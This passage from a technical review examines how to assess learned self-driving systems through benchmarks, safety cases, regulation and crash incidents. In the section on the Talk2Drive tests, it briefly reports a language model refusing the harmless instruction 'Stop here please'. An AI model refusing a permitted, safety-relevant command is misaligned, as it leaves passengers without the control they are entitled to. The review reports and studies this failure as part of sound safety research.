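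Dauner and colleagues then combined PDM-Closed with a learned correction that changes only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead. The open-loop score doubled from 42 to 84. Both closed-loop scores stayed the same because nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of the path, so the correction did not affect how the simulated car drove.

*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents nuPlan's own results, found the same split between learned and rule-based planners. It cautions that the reactive traffic uses a formula similar to the Intelligent Driver Model, which may favour that planner. But in Dauner and colleagues' tests, that planner's scores with reactive and recorded traffic differ by only one point, so this advantage can't explain much of the reversal. All these planners received perfect information about the scene, so the tests didn't cover failures to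 detect pedestrians.

Open-loop scores can be more informative when they include safety. NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, tests a four-second path against recorded traffic and calculates

PDMS = NC · DAC · (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

where NC stands for avoiding collisions that are the car's fault, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping enough time to collision, C for comfort and EP for progress along the route. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* compared published results of eight planners on NAVSIM with their scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA. The rank correlation was 0.90, and only 3 of the 28 possible pairs of planners changed order. For plain distance from the human path, the paper reports a correlation of −0.36 across seven planners, where −1 would be ideal. Its own table gives about −0.14, but with so few planners neither value differs clearly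 from zero.

Progress predicted the closed-loop score much better (correlation 0.83) than avoiding collisions did (0.45). One reason is that the planners hardly differed in collisions. The scoring formula may be another. It multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and, under one set of rules, 0.7 for driving too slowly. Under those rules, a car that finishes the route but hits a pedestrian scores 50, slightly more than the 49 for a car that finishes without hitting anyone but is penalized twice for driving too slowly.

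The planner SafeDrive had the best safety scores but a poor closed-loop ranking. The paper attributes the poor ranking to penalties for slow driving, but it also states that the ranking rules count speed separately, so this explanation is doubtful.

### Approving an update

Development teams need to know whether a new version drives better than the old one, which is harder than ranking unrelated planners. *ContinualDrive* (2026) put a learned planner called PlanTF through 12 series of training updates. In all 12, the final version scored lower than the original on four closed-loop measures, but in six of them its average distance from recorded human paths had fallen. In one case, the error over eight seconds fell by 1.5 metres while the closed-loop score dropped from 0.528 to 0.454.

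Two simple release rules based on open-loop error would have approved seven of these versions between them. The decline was statistically detectable in only three of the seven, so some may have been about as good as the original. Open-loop error ranked the 12 results reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.77, but it was unreliable for deciding whether an update should replace the version already in the cars.

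*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* also cites a more encouraging result from Waymo: within one family of models, closed-loop failures fell predictably as open-loop error fell, though this relationship did not hold between families. Open-loop tests may therefore be more useful to a team that only enlarges its model and training data than to one that changes the model's design.

### Faults in the test itself

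Closed-loop tests have their own weaknesses. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that the standard controller in Bench2Drive sometimes ignores the model's steering and steers towards the next point on the route instead. In some scenarios it did so in more than half of the frames. They switched this off and repeated a set of ten routes with two well-known models:

| Driver | Standard controller | Model always steers |
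|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.42 | 19.76 |
| VAD | 52.37 | 52.49 |
| Constant speed of 5 m/s, no sensors | 48.57 | Not applicable |

Repeated runs of one model can differ by about 5 points, so under the standard controller the two models' scores were barely distinguishable from that of a car that ignores its surroundings. UniAD's drop of 34 points is far too large to be explained by this variation, and it shows that much of the model's earlier performance depended on the controller.

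The benchmark's comfort score was also misleading. It divides each drive into one-second segments, and a stationary car is rated comfortable in all of them. Across eight models, the score correlated at 0.97 with the time spent standing still. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues recommend scoring comfort per metre driven, which reduced this correlation to 0.06. An assessor who receives a closed-loop score as evidence should therefore ask for the recorded drives as well.

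### Models without a perception interface

Whole-vehicle tests matter most for end-to-end models, because engineers have few alternatives. Suppose the maker of the example car replaces its pedestrian network, brake rule and path planner with one network that turns images into a path. The system no longer outputs a list of pedestrians, so engineers can't apply the 90% detection requirement, the weighted recall or the FMEA row "does not report a pedestrian". If the car hits a pedestrian, engineers can't easily tell whether the network failed to detect her, predicted that she would stop, or gave too little weight to avoiding her.

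Hazard analysis of the vehicle, scenario tests and crash statistics still work, but they mostly detect bad behaviour without locating its cause. Engineers therefore have less guidance on what to repair and which other situations the same weakness might affect.

Vision-language-action models combine camera images with text to produce driving actions, and often explain those actions in words. A passenger can give such a car an instruction, which creates hazards that a conventional analysis of sensors and brakes doesn't cover.

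### Instructions that the car should refuse

In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) propose a method for these hazards and apply it to SimLingo, a camera-based research model that drives in CARLA. They start with HARA and combine the model's functions with nine driving situations, such as reversing, overtaking or waiting at an intersection. For each, they ask what a dangerous instruction could cause. An instruction to reverse may be reasonable in an empty car park but could kill someone behind the car in a busy street.

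Ordinary HARA considers only hazardous events. Yu and colleagues add "Safe Events", which describe what should happen when the car receives a harmless instruction. They use both kinds of event to derive two reusable argument patterns, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting adequate ones. Engineers fill in the details of their own system and attach evidence to each claim.

The patterns give assessors something definite to test, which end-to-end models otherwise lack. A tester can give the same instruction in many scenes and count wrong acceptances and wrong refusals. However, Yu and colleagues do not rate Safe Events for severity, exposure or controllability, because they consider these events non-hazardous. Refusing a harmless instruction can still be dangerous, for example when a passenger says "stop" after noticing a child behind the car.

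The argument is also limited to the simulator. One of its claims is that SimLingo processes camera information properly, which is no easier to verify than the requirement "detect pedestrians". In Hu and colleagues' table, SimLingo successfully completed 67.27% of Bench2Drive's 220 routes and failed the other 72. These routes are deliberately difficult, so the figure doesn't predict performance in ordinary driving, but it would be weak support for a claim that the model is safe enough.

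### A language model between driver and car

In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) examined a related design, the open-source system Talk2Drive, against two of the ISO documents. A speech recogniser transcribes what the driver says, and a general-purpose language model selects a command for the car. They spoke 30 instructions to the system with each of four language models, but no car moved during the test.

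| Language model | Mean delay | Longest delay | Distance at 50 km/h during the mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 25 m |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 43 m |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 51 m |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | More than 17.5 s | 105 s | More than 240 m |

Feakins and colleagues treat this delay as a problem under ISO 21448. All four models now have successors, which may be faster, but speech recognition alone took an average of at least 1.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 17 metres. Such a delay is acceptable for an instruction to turn right at the next junction but far too long for an instruction to brake.

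ISO/PAS 8800 also calls for value alignment, which it relates to human values and to what people expect the system to do. In one run, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused the instruction "Stop here please". In another, the speech recogniser returned nothing for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to move to the left lane. The refusal is a plausible case of misalignment, and Yu and colleagues' second pattern would cover it. The second error looks more like missing input validation, since ordinary code could have rejected the empty transcript before it reached the language model.

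The models agreed with a simple keyword rule on 57% to 70% of the instructions. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, because the rule itself could be wrong. For example, the rule and all four models translated "Please speed up" into a lane change to the left. Feakins and colleagues present the errors as proof that such failures can happen, because 30 instructions are too few to estimate how often they do.

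For value alignment, ISO/PAS 8800 suggests adversarial testing, an ethical framework, a specification of values, reward modelling and robustness testing. A carmaker that buys access to a general-purpose model can carry out the adversarial and robustness testing. It can write its values into the model's standing instructions, but it can't inspect the training data or most of the training process. A supplier's update could also change how the model responds to "stop", so the carmaker would have to repeat its tests after every update.

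### Reasons that may not be the real ones

A model's written explanations may not reliably replace the lost interface. Hu and colleagues warn that such explanations don't faithfully reflect the process behind the model's actions. If an explanation says that the car is slowing for a pedestrian, an engineer still can't be sure what the model detected. A model may also hallucinate, producing a confident statement with no basis in the scene, so its explanation may give an invented reason for a wrong decision. Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is inherent in language models or whether developers can control it.

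Engineers can test a driving model's explanation by changing the cause it gives. If the explanation is that the car is slowing for a pedestrian, they can remove the pedestrian from the simulated scene and run it again. If the car still slows down in the same place, the pedestrian wasn't necessary for the decision. Engineers would have to repeat the test in many scenes, because a model's explanations can be right in some scenes and not in others. Researchers also score driving explanations on how fluently they are worded, but those scores can't show whether an explanation is right.

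Yu and colleagues note that explanations help passengers feel safe. If the explanations are unreliable, that feeling may lead a passenger or supervising driver to trust the car when they should intervene.

### The case for end-to-end models

Modular systems lose information at every interface. A pedestrian detector that passes on only positions discards whether someone is looking at a phone or chasing a ball. An end-to-end model can use such details even if no one specified them. A model with general knowledge from text and pictures might also recognise why a waiting school bus calls for a lower speed. Hu and colleagues add that errors in one module carry over to the next, and that hand-written rules often fail in rare situations.

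Driving scores on Bench2Drive have risen from about 46 for UniAD to about 85 for SimLingo. It's less clear that language caused the improvement. Hu and colleagues attribute a score of 85.94 to SimLingo's alignment of language with actions, but their table lists that score for a base version and 85.07 for SimLingo itself. SparseDriveV2, which chooses among fixed candidate paths without a language model, has since reached 89.15. On a Waymo benchmark of rare situations, where people rate the planned paths, the best model with language in Hu and colleagues' table scored 7.99 and the best without it scored 8.04.

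### Restoring something to check

Developers can train an end-to-end model to produce auxiliary outputs alongside its path, such as a list of detected objects, so that engineers can again measure missed pedestrians. However, the path may not depend on the list. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues noticed that UniAD handles perception and prediction well, but its planner makes little use of the results. This was a side observation, not a full experiment, but it is a good reason to repeat the earlier check on concepts, this time observing whether the path changes.

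Another option is to separate slow reasoning from fast control. In a dual-system design, the language model gives general guidance, and a conventional planner or a smaller learned one calculates the path and enforces physical limits. This also reduces delay. Hu and colleagues consider a response within 50 milliseconds necessary for safety-critical use, and say that models that do everything themselves do not meet this requirement. The planner still needs to know where the pedestrians are, though, and the language model could mislead it by wrongly describing a scene as safe.

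A separate checker can examine the path, whatever produced it, if the checker has its own perception. The maker of the example car could keep the old pedestrian network and brake rule as this checker. The network would still miss 10% of pedestrian appearances, but engineers could keep measuring those misses and testing the rule, which they can't do with the model that replaced the network and rule.

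## Safety cases that combine both families

The maker of the example car could have a hazard analysis, a measured miss rate, a tested brake rule and a record of track tests, and still not know whether together they show that the car is safe. A safety case is the argument that connects this evidence to the claim that the car is safe. It can combine the two families of methods because evidence from either can support the same claim.

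### Claims, evidence and the step between them

Toulmin's model divides an argument into six parts. Suppose a pedestrian comes into view 25 metres ahead of the example car. The car can stop in time if the network reports the pedestrian in at least three of the first seven frames. Developers run the network on recordings of 3,000 such pedestrians, none of them in the training data, and it succeeds every time.

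| Part | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The network reports pedestrians on the road early enough |
| Data | It had no failures with 3,000 recorded pedestrians |
| Warrant | People on the road resemble the people in the recordings |
| Backing | The recordings come from the same camera on the same streets |
| Qualifier | In at least 99.9% of cases, with 95% confidence |
| Rebuttal | Unless it is dusk, when nobody made recordings |

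Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, is a way of drawing such arguments. Rectangles contain claims, called goals. Parallelograms contain strategies for splitting a claim into smaller ones, and circles contain evidence. Further shapes are for context and assumptions. Written as a list, a small argument for the example car might be:

- Goal: the car stops before it reaches a pedestrian who comes into view at least 25 metres ahead.
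- Context: the car travels at up to 50 km/h on dry roads in daylight.
- Assumption: the brakes respond within 0.2 seconds and slow the car at 8 m/s².
- Strategy: argue separately about the network and the brake rule.
- First sub-goal: the network reports the pedestrian in three of the first seven frames. The evidence is the test on 3,000 recordings, the usual ML-specific way to evaluate a trained network.
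- Second sub-goal: the software brakes when it receives those reports. The evidence is full MC/DC of the brake rule, an established method.

The argument is weakest at the step from the network to the vehicle, which a GSN diagram shows only as an arrow. Arguments about learned components tend to be weakest there, because neither family has a dependable way to convert a network's score into a collision rate. By the rule of three, 3,000 successes with no failures still leave a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 plausible. If each car in a fleet of a million has one such encounter a year, that rate would allow 1,000 collisions a year. The recordings also come from a car that someone else was driving, so they may not include the change in the camera's view when the example car brakes and its nose dips.

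Drawing a safety argument as a GSN diagram doesn't strengthen it. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that GSN offers little help in judging whether evidence is good enough, and that teams sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made.

### AMLAS, the York method

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how to build a safety case for a learned component while developing it. AMLAS has six stages. The team fills in a GSN pattern at the end of each stage, and can return to an earlier stage if it finds a problem.

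1. In scoping, the team decides which of the vehicle's safety requirements apply to the learned component. One example is that the component must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing when the car is 50 metres away.
2. In the requirements stage, the team translates this into something measurable. For instance, the box that the model draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person.
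3. In data management, the team specifies and collects three separate data sets, for development, for the developers' own tests and for verification.
4. In model learning, developers train the model, test it on the second data set and record the reasons for their design choices.
5. In verification, the team tests the finished model on the third data set, which must not have influenced its training, or tries to prove its properties formally.
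6. In deployment, the team integrates the model into the vehicle, tests the combination and plans how the vehicle will respond to the model's errors.

AMLAS covers only the learned component. It assumes that the vehicle-level requirements are correct. The evidence for this belongs in the safety case for the whole vehicle. A team could complete all six stages for the example network, and the car could still hit a child who steps out 10 metres ahead.

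*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that safety requirements in AMLAS always concern the model's performance and robustness. The rule from the dusk scenario, that the software must not release the brakes because of a few missed frames, would therefore belong in the vehicle's safety case. AMLAS is also mainly for supervised learning that ends before deployment, so it is less suited to a planner trained by reinforcement learning.

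### UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800

UL 4600 starts from the vehicle and lists in detail the topics that the safety case has to address, from sensor faults to maintenance. It doesn't prescribe a design or a pass mark, and a developer can argue that a topic doesn't apply. An independent assessor, who can work for the same company as the developer, then reviews the case.

The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements tied to particular claims. In the example, the developer could count how often the network in the fleet's cars detects a pedestrian too late to stop from 50 km/h. If this happens in more than 1 encounter in 1,000, the claim is false and the developer has to revise the case, even if the driver braked and prevented harm every time.

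ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on the assurance argument for the AI system. That argument becomes part of the argument for the vehicle function that uses the system. The document doesn't set an acceptable miss rate, so developers still have to justify their own.

By the end of 2030 at the latest, ISO must replace ISO/PAS 8800 with another type of document or withdraw it. ISO published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which is valid for three years and which ISO can extend once by up to three more.

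### SMIRK, an open safety case

Commercial developers rarely publish a complete safety case. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published one for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. They believe it was the first complete use of AMLAS by people who had not helped develop it.

SMIRK resembles the example car with a radar added. When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a YOLO detector searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a monitor checks whether the image of the person resembles the training data, and a few rules check that the detection is physically plausible. The car brakes only if the detection passes these checks.

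The operational design domain is deliberately limited to a rural road on a clear day, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.

In its hazard analysis, the team identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something that isn't a pedestrian. It rated the second as much harder to control, since a driver can brake for a missed pedestrian but can't counteract unwanted emergency braking. This is why the system is designed not to brake when there is doubt.

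The simulator produced 4,928 scenes with eight human figures and 100 scenes with five simple shapes, such as cones. Each data set has its own figures. The training set contains two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, and the verification set contains a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. Testing the detector on figures it has not seen is much stricter than holding out a random sample of the images. Engineers who had not developed the model led the verification.

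The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs images like those it was trained on well, so a large reconstruction error suggests that an image is unlike them. The monitor was unreliable at close range, so the team switched it off for objects within 10 metres. Once the monitor rejects an object, the object stays rejected, so one wrong rejection can leave a pedestrian unprotected for the rest of the encounter.

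The table gives the results on the verification set for the four main requirements on errors.

| Requirement | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Finds at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses at most 7% within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Has at most 0.1% false detections per image within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Misses a pedestrian twice or more in at most 1% of five-frame sequences within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |

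The detector fails the third requirement on its own but meets it with the monitor. However, within 80 metres the monitor removed 2,762 correct detections along with 307 false ones, or about nine correct detections for each false one.

About 92% of the correct detections that the monitor removed were of the construction worker. Each pedestrian figure appears in the same set of scenes, so the published counts imply that SMIRK with its monitor misses the worker in about 9% of images within 50 metres, more than the 7% limit. He may have looked unlike the three people in the training data. If so, the monitor worked as intended by detecting an unfamiliar person, but as a result the car would not brake for him.

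Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements. They examined children separately, as the most troublesome group, and found that the limits still held, but they did not examine the worker separately. The 2.3% in the last row also exceeds the written requirement. They count it as a pass because they use a limit of 3% in their results, but they do not explain the change.

The team then tested the complete system in 25 pedestrian scenarios, chosen by pairwise testing from 2,430 combinations. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car had barely slowed before impact. Both collisions counted as passes because the criterion was only that SMIRK start braking. SMIRK braked on time in all four scenarios with the construction worker, but four are too few to show that the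 misses in the image test are harmless.

The paper acknowledges other limits. The simulated scenes contain only what someone scripts, so the detector had hardly any examples of things that are not pedestrians. All pedestrians share one radar signature. The team says nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and industry partners were reluctant to have their names on anything that might suggest liability. Even so, the safety case needed 34 separate items, from requirements and data sets to test logs, and a case for a city street would be far larger.

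### How much confidence an argument deserves

Assessors might calculate their confidence in such a case. If all 34 items have to be right, and an assessor is independently 99% sure of each, their confidence in the whole case is 0.99³⁴, or 71%. If the team divides every item into two, and the assessor is 99% sure of each half, confidence falls to 50%. The system hasn't changed, so the number depends on how finely the team divided the argument as well as how good the argument is.

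*Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine-Learning*, by Simon Burton and Benjamin Herd (2023), identifies three sources of doubt in a safety argument: the stated context may be wrong, the evidence may be unsound, or the inference from evidence to claim may not hold. For SMIRK, an assessor could question whether the simulated road represents a real one, whether the labels and counts are correct, and whether good detection in single images leads to timely braking. More test images would reduce only some of these doubts. Burton and Herd conclude that a robust argument needs qualitative reasoning as well as measurements, and that developers should keep refining it after deployment.

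Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 adds defeaters to the safety argument. These are explicit reasons why a claim or an inference might be wrong. A defeater for the example car could be "none of the 3,000 recorded pedestrians was pushing a bicycle". The developers can refute it by recording such people, narrow the claim to exclude them, or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The goal is a level of confidence that credible new information would not overturn.

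Chen and colleagues, one of whom works at the self-driving company Wayve, developed an Assurance 2.0 template for vehicles with end-to-end models. They split the safety case into requirements, verification and validation, and the period after deployment. They divide each phase into development steps and examine each step under six headings from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. The template makes some omissions less likely, such as failing to ask who labelled the training images. Chen and colleagues hope it will also make the set of arguments complete, but this is doubtful, because a team can write something under every heading and still miss a hazard such as a pedestrian between two parked cars.

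Confirmation bias is listed among the problems that Assurance 2.0 has not yet solved. Nancy Leveson, the inventor of STPA, has long criticised safety cases for encouraging it. She argues that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. The standard example is a British Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" had undermined its safety case.

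Defenders reply that Haddon-Cave wanted shorter, more honest safety cases and did not call for abolishing them. Engineers who follow a prescriptive standard can also see what they expect to see. Defeaters assign someone to look for faults, but a team will probably overlook the same things when it writes defeaters as when it writes claims. Outside reviewers with access to the data are a better remedy. SMIRK's treatment of the construction worker is a mild case of the problem, and any reader can find it because the team published its counts.

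### How Waymo decides on a release

Waymo keeps its safety case private but has published the reasoning behind it. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues, 2023) sorts hazards by whether they come from the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour or the operation of the service. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025) proposes criteria for approving a new software release. It treats approval as a judgement that people make about the remaining risk after reviewing several kinds of evidence.

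Some of the evidence compares the software with a model of a sober human driver who always watches the road. Waymo reported in 2022 that, in reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model driver would have avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software would have avoided 75%. The reconstructions only cover crashes that human drivers had, so the comparison can't reveal situations that only the software handles badly.

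Outsiders can evaluate this method, but they can't tell how close a particular release came to failing it. An independent audit would help, depending on what the auditors examine. Auditors who look only at a company's safety management can confirm that it reviews its test results, but they would have to examine those results to discover that a monitor rejects construction workers.

### What regulators ask for

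The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules have two versions. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, while a global technical regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

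The official session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) describe drafts that rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers need an audited safety management system and credible test tools, and must record safety-relevant data. The driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The rules thus require a safety case but do not settle what evidence would be enough for a learned component.

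Regulation 185 will enter into force in about late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries concerned object within six months of the July 2026 notification (United Nations, 2026). UN News had expected it to enter into force in about a month. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

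CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the framework excludes driver assistance systems. The framework therefore wouldn't require a safety case for the example car, SMIRK or the hands-free level 2 systems that are becoming more common.

The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, which also combine tests with an assessment of the manufacturer's safety concept and safety management. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Act left much of the detail for the government to write later, and in 2025 the government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

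In the United States, by contrast, federal vehicle standards are mostly designed around human drivers, according to Congressional Research Service (2026). The road safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed a voluntary programme to evaluate and oversee automated vehicles but has withdrawn it, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

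In July 2026, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, described a plan for binding requirements in an interview (*US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, Claims Journal, 2026). The agency wants to identify "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and tests that measure them, so that a manufacturer can know "with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. It will first ask for public comments and hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends. The same month, it sent developers a letter telling them to keep their vehicles from obstructing emergency crews. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the letter calls this failure a "functional insufficiency", the term from ISO 21448, but sets no performance standard.

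Objective tests are easier to enforce than a safety case and leave less room for a persuasive but weak argument. However, developers who know the tests can train their networks to pass them. A network that detects every test dummy may still miss a construction worker, and a regulator who asks only for the test results will have no reason to check for that failure.

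## Road incidents and what the methods would have examined

Faults that tests and safety cases miss may appear on the road. Six documented incidents, all from the United States, provide a rough check on both kinds of method.

The investigators were trying to find out what happened, not to judge assessment methods. Every statement here about which method could have found a fault is therefore analysis made in hindsight, which makes faults look easier to find than they were. A HAZOP team that applies eight guide words to ten attributes of 50 kinds of road user has 4,000 deviations to consider. After a crash, one of them looks obvious. The fairer question is whether the team had a reason to examine it beforehand, when it was one of 4,000. The cases also can't show how often a method succeeds, because hazards that engineers remove in time don't lead to crash reports. The companies may already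 have used some of these methods.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with an experimental Uber driving system killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

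Smart Cities Dive reports that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. At 40 mph (64 km/h), a car covers about 100 metres in that time. But the system kept changing its label for her, such as between "vehicle" and "other". According to *Blind Spot*, an article on the crash, the system reset its tracking each time and so did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path. A tracker calculates speed from successive positions, so after a reset it has only one position and cannot distinguish a walking person from a stationary object.

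About 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her as if she were standing still. Moments later it identified her as a moving bicycle and dropped the plan. Uber's developers had disabled emergency steering and braking because these functions behaved erratically, and Volvo's own emergency braking was inactive while the computer was driving. The car therefore began to slow only gently. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it was still travelling at 40 mph (64 km/h). With the example car's brakes and a delay of 0.2 seconds, full braking at that moment would have reduced the impact speed to about 21 km/h.

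The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video on a mobile device and that Uber's test unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB did not name a neural network as the probable cause, although the unstable labels may well have come from one.

In hindsight, established methods had a good chance of finding this fault. A HAZOP team could have applied the guide word "other than" to an object's label and asked what happens to the object's history. If ordinary code deleted the history, a unit test with an artificial object that changes label halfway across the road would have exposed the problem, even if the tester had not thought of bicycles. STPA could also have shown that, with emergency braking disabled, only the operator could command a hard stop. The nearest ML-specific method is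 to run the classifier on video and count how often each person's label changes. That could have revealed the instability in advance, but not how the tracker responded to it.

Uber told the NTSB that its later software would have identified the woman and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is weak evidence of a general improvement, because developers can adjust software until it handles one known scene.

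### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the robotaxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident. The robotaxi slowed slightly just before hitting her, and its left wheel ran over her before it stopped.

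The software then misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over instead of staying where it was, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She was out of view of the car's lidar object detection. The car had also misjudged its location and did not recognise that it was already in the lane beside the kerb. California later suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging.

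News summaries of Exponent's findings do not show whether the faulty collision classifier was a learned component. Koopman (2024) notes that the public version of the technical analysis is redacted.

An event tree is probably the established method that fits this incident best. It starts with the collision and branches according to whether the car identifies what it hit, locates the person, and moves or stays. One branch ends with the car moving while someone is underneath. Engineers using STPA would find the same hazard by asking when pulling over is unsafe. They had a reason to ask this beforehand, since they had designed the manoeuvre. They could also have allowed for an unreliable classifier. If dragging someone is 1,000 times worse than blocking a lane unnecessarily, the car should move only when the chance that someone is underneath is below about 1 in 1,000.

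ML-specific methods help less here. Developers could measure how often a classifier confuses frontal and side impacts, but they would have very few recordings of people thrown against a car. An out-of-distribution detector might have flagged the impact as unusual, but a common response to such an alarm is to move the car to a supposedly safe place, and that manoeuvre was the harmful part of this incident.

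### Two collisions with one pickup

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was towing a pickup backwards and at an angle. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the truck was driving straight ahead in a shared turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had passengers, and nobody was hurt.

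Waymo (2024) attributes the collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the truck and the pickup, which led its software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. Suppose the software predicts that vehicles will move in the direction they point. If a pickup travels at 10 m/s and points 20 degrees to one side of its actual course, the predicted position after two seconds is 6.8 metres too far to that side. The software may then predict that the lane will be clear. Waymo has not published how its predictor worked, and the recall report has no entry for the cause, so the report does not show that a learned component was at fault.

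A HAZOP team could have asked what happens if a vehicle moves in a direction other than the one it points in, but it would have needed unusual luck to think of a pickup at this angle across two lanes. HAZOP is therefore mostly useful for explaining this incident afterwards.

Monitoring the predictions is more promising because it does not require anyone to anticipate the tow truck. The mismatch persisted, so each new observation of the pickup should have contradicted the previous prediction. A running total of prediction errors, like the one used in change-point detection, might have raised an alarm before contact. That depends on how long the car had been observing the pickup, which Waymo does not report.

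The second collision is an example of a shared error. If one car misjudges the pickup, another with the same software can be expected to do the same, whereas one human driver's mistake makes another's only slightly more likely. Waymo began updating its cars nine days after the second collision and had updated all 444 by 12 January 2024.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the 2025 school-bus incidents to an interaction between an old function and a new one. Waymo's software had long included a feature that kept its cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was obstructing the bus or another priority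 vehicle. The car then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the new release broadly |
| 22 September | First known incident, found through field monitoring |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides on an urgent software fix |
| 5 to 17 November | All 3,067 affected cars receive the fix |
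| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes another stopped school bus in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix worked |

Waymo linked this behaviour to 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025, and to no collisions. NHTSA put the fleet's mileage at about two million miles a week, which implies one citation per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a million miles of ordinary test driving would have had a 43% chance of producing no citations. Citations probably understate the problem. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from an NHTSA official to Waymo, mentions 19 incidents that the Austin school district documented. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving when children were being picked up or dropped off.

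A targeted test seems much more likely to have found the problem. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its signals on, so the situation belongs in any list of test scenarios for Austin. Testers could have run the old and new releases through many simulated encounters and checked whether the car stayed stopped. Analysts using STPA could have found the conflict between waiting for the bus and getting out of its way.

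The closest method made for machine learning is to compare the two versions of the predictor on recorded encounters. But better predictions could have produced worse driving, because the danger arose from how another function used them. Waymo does not say whether the predictor was learned or whether its predictions were wrong.

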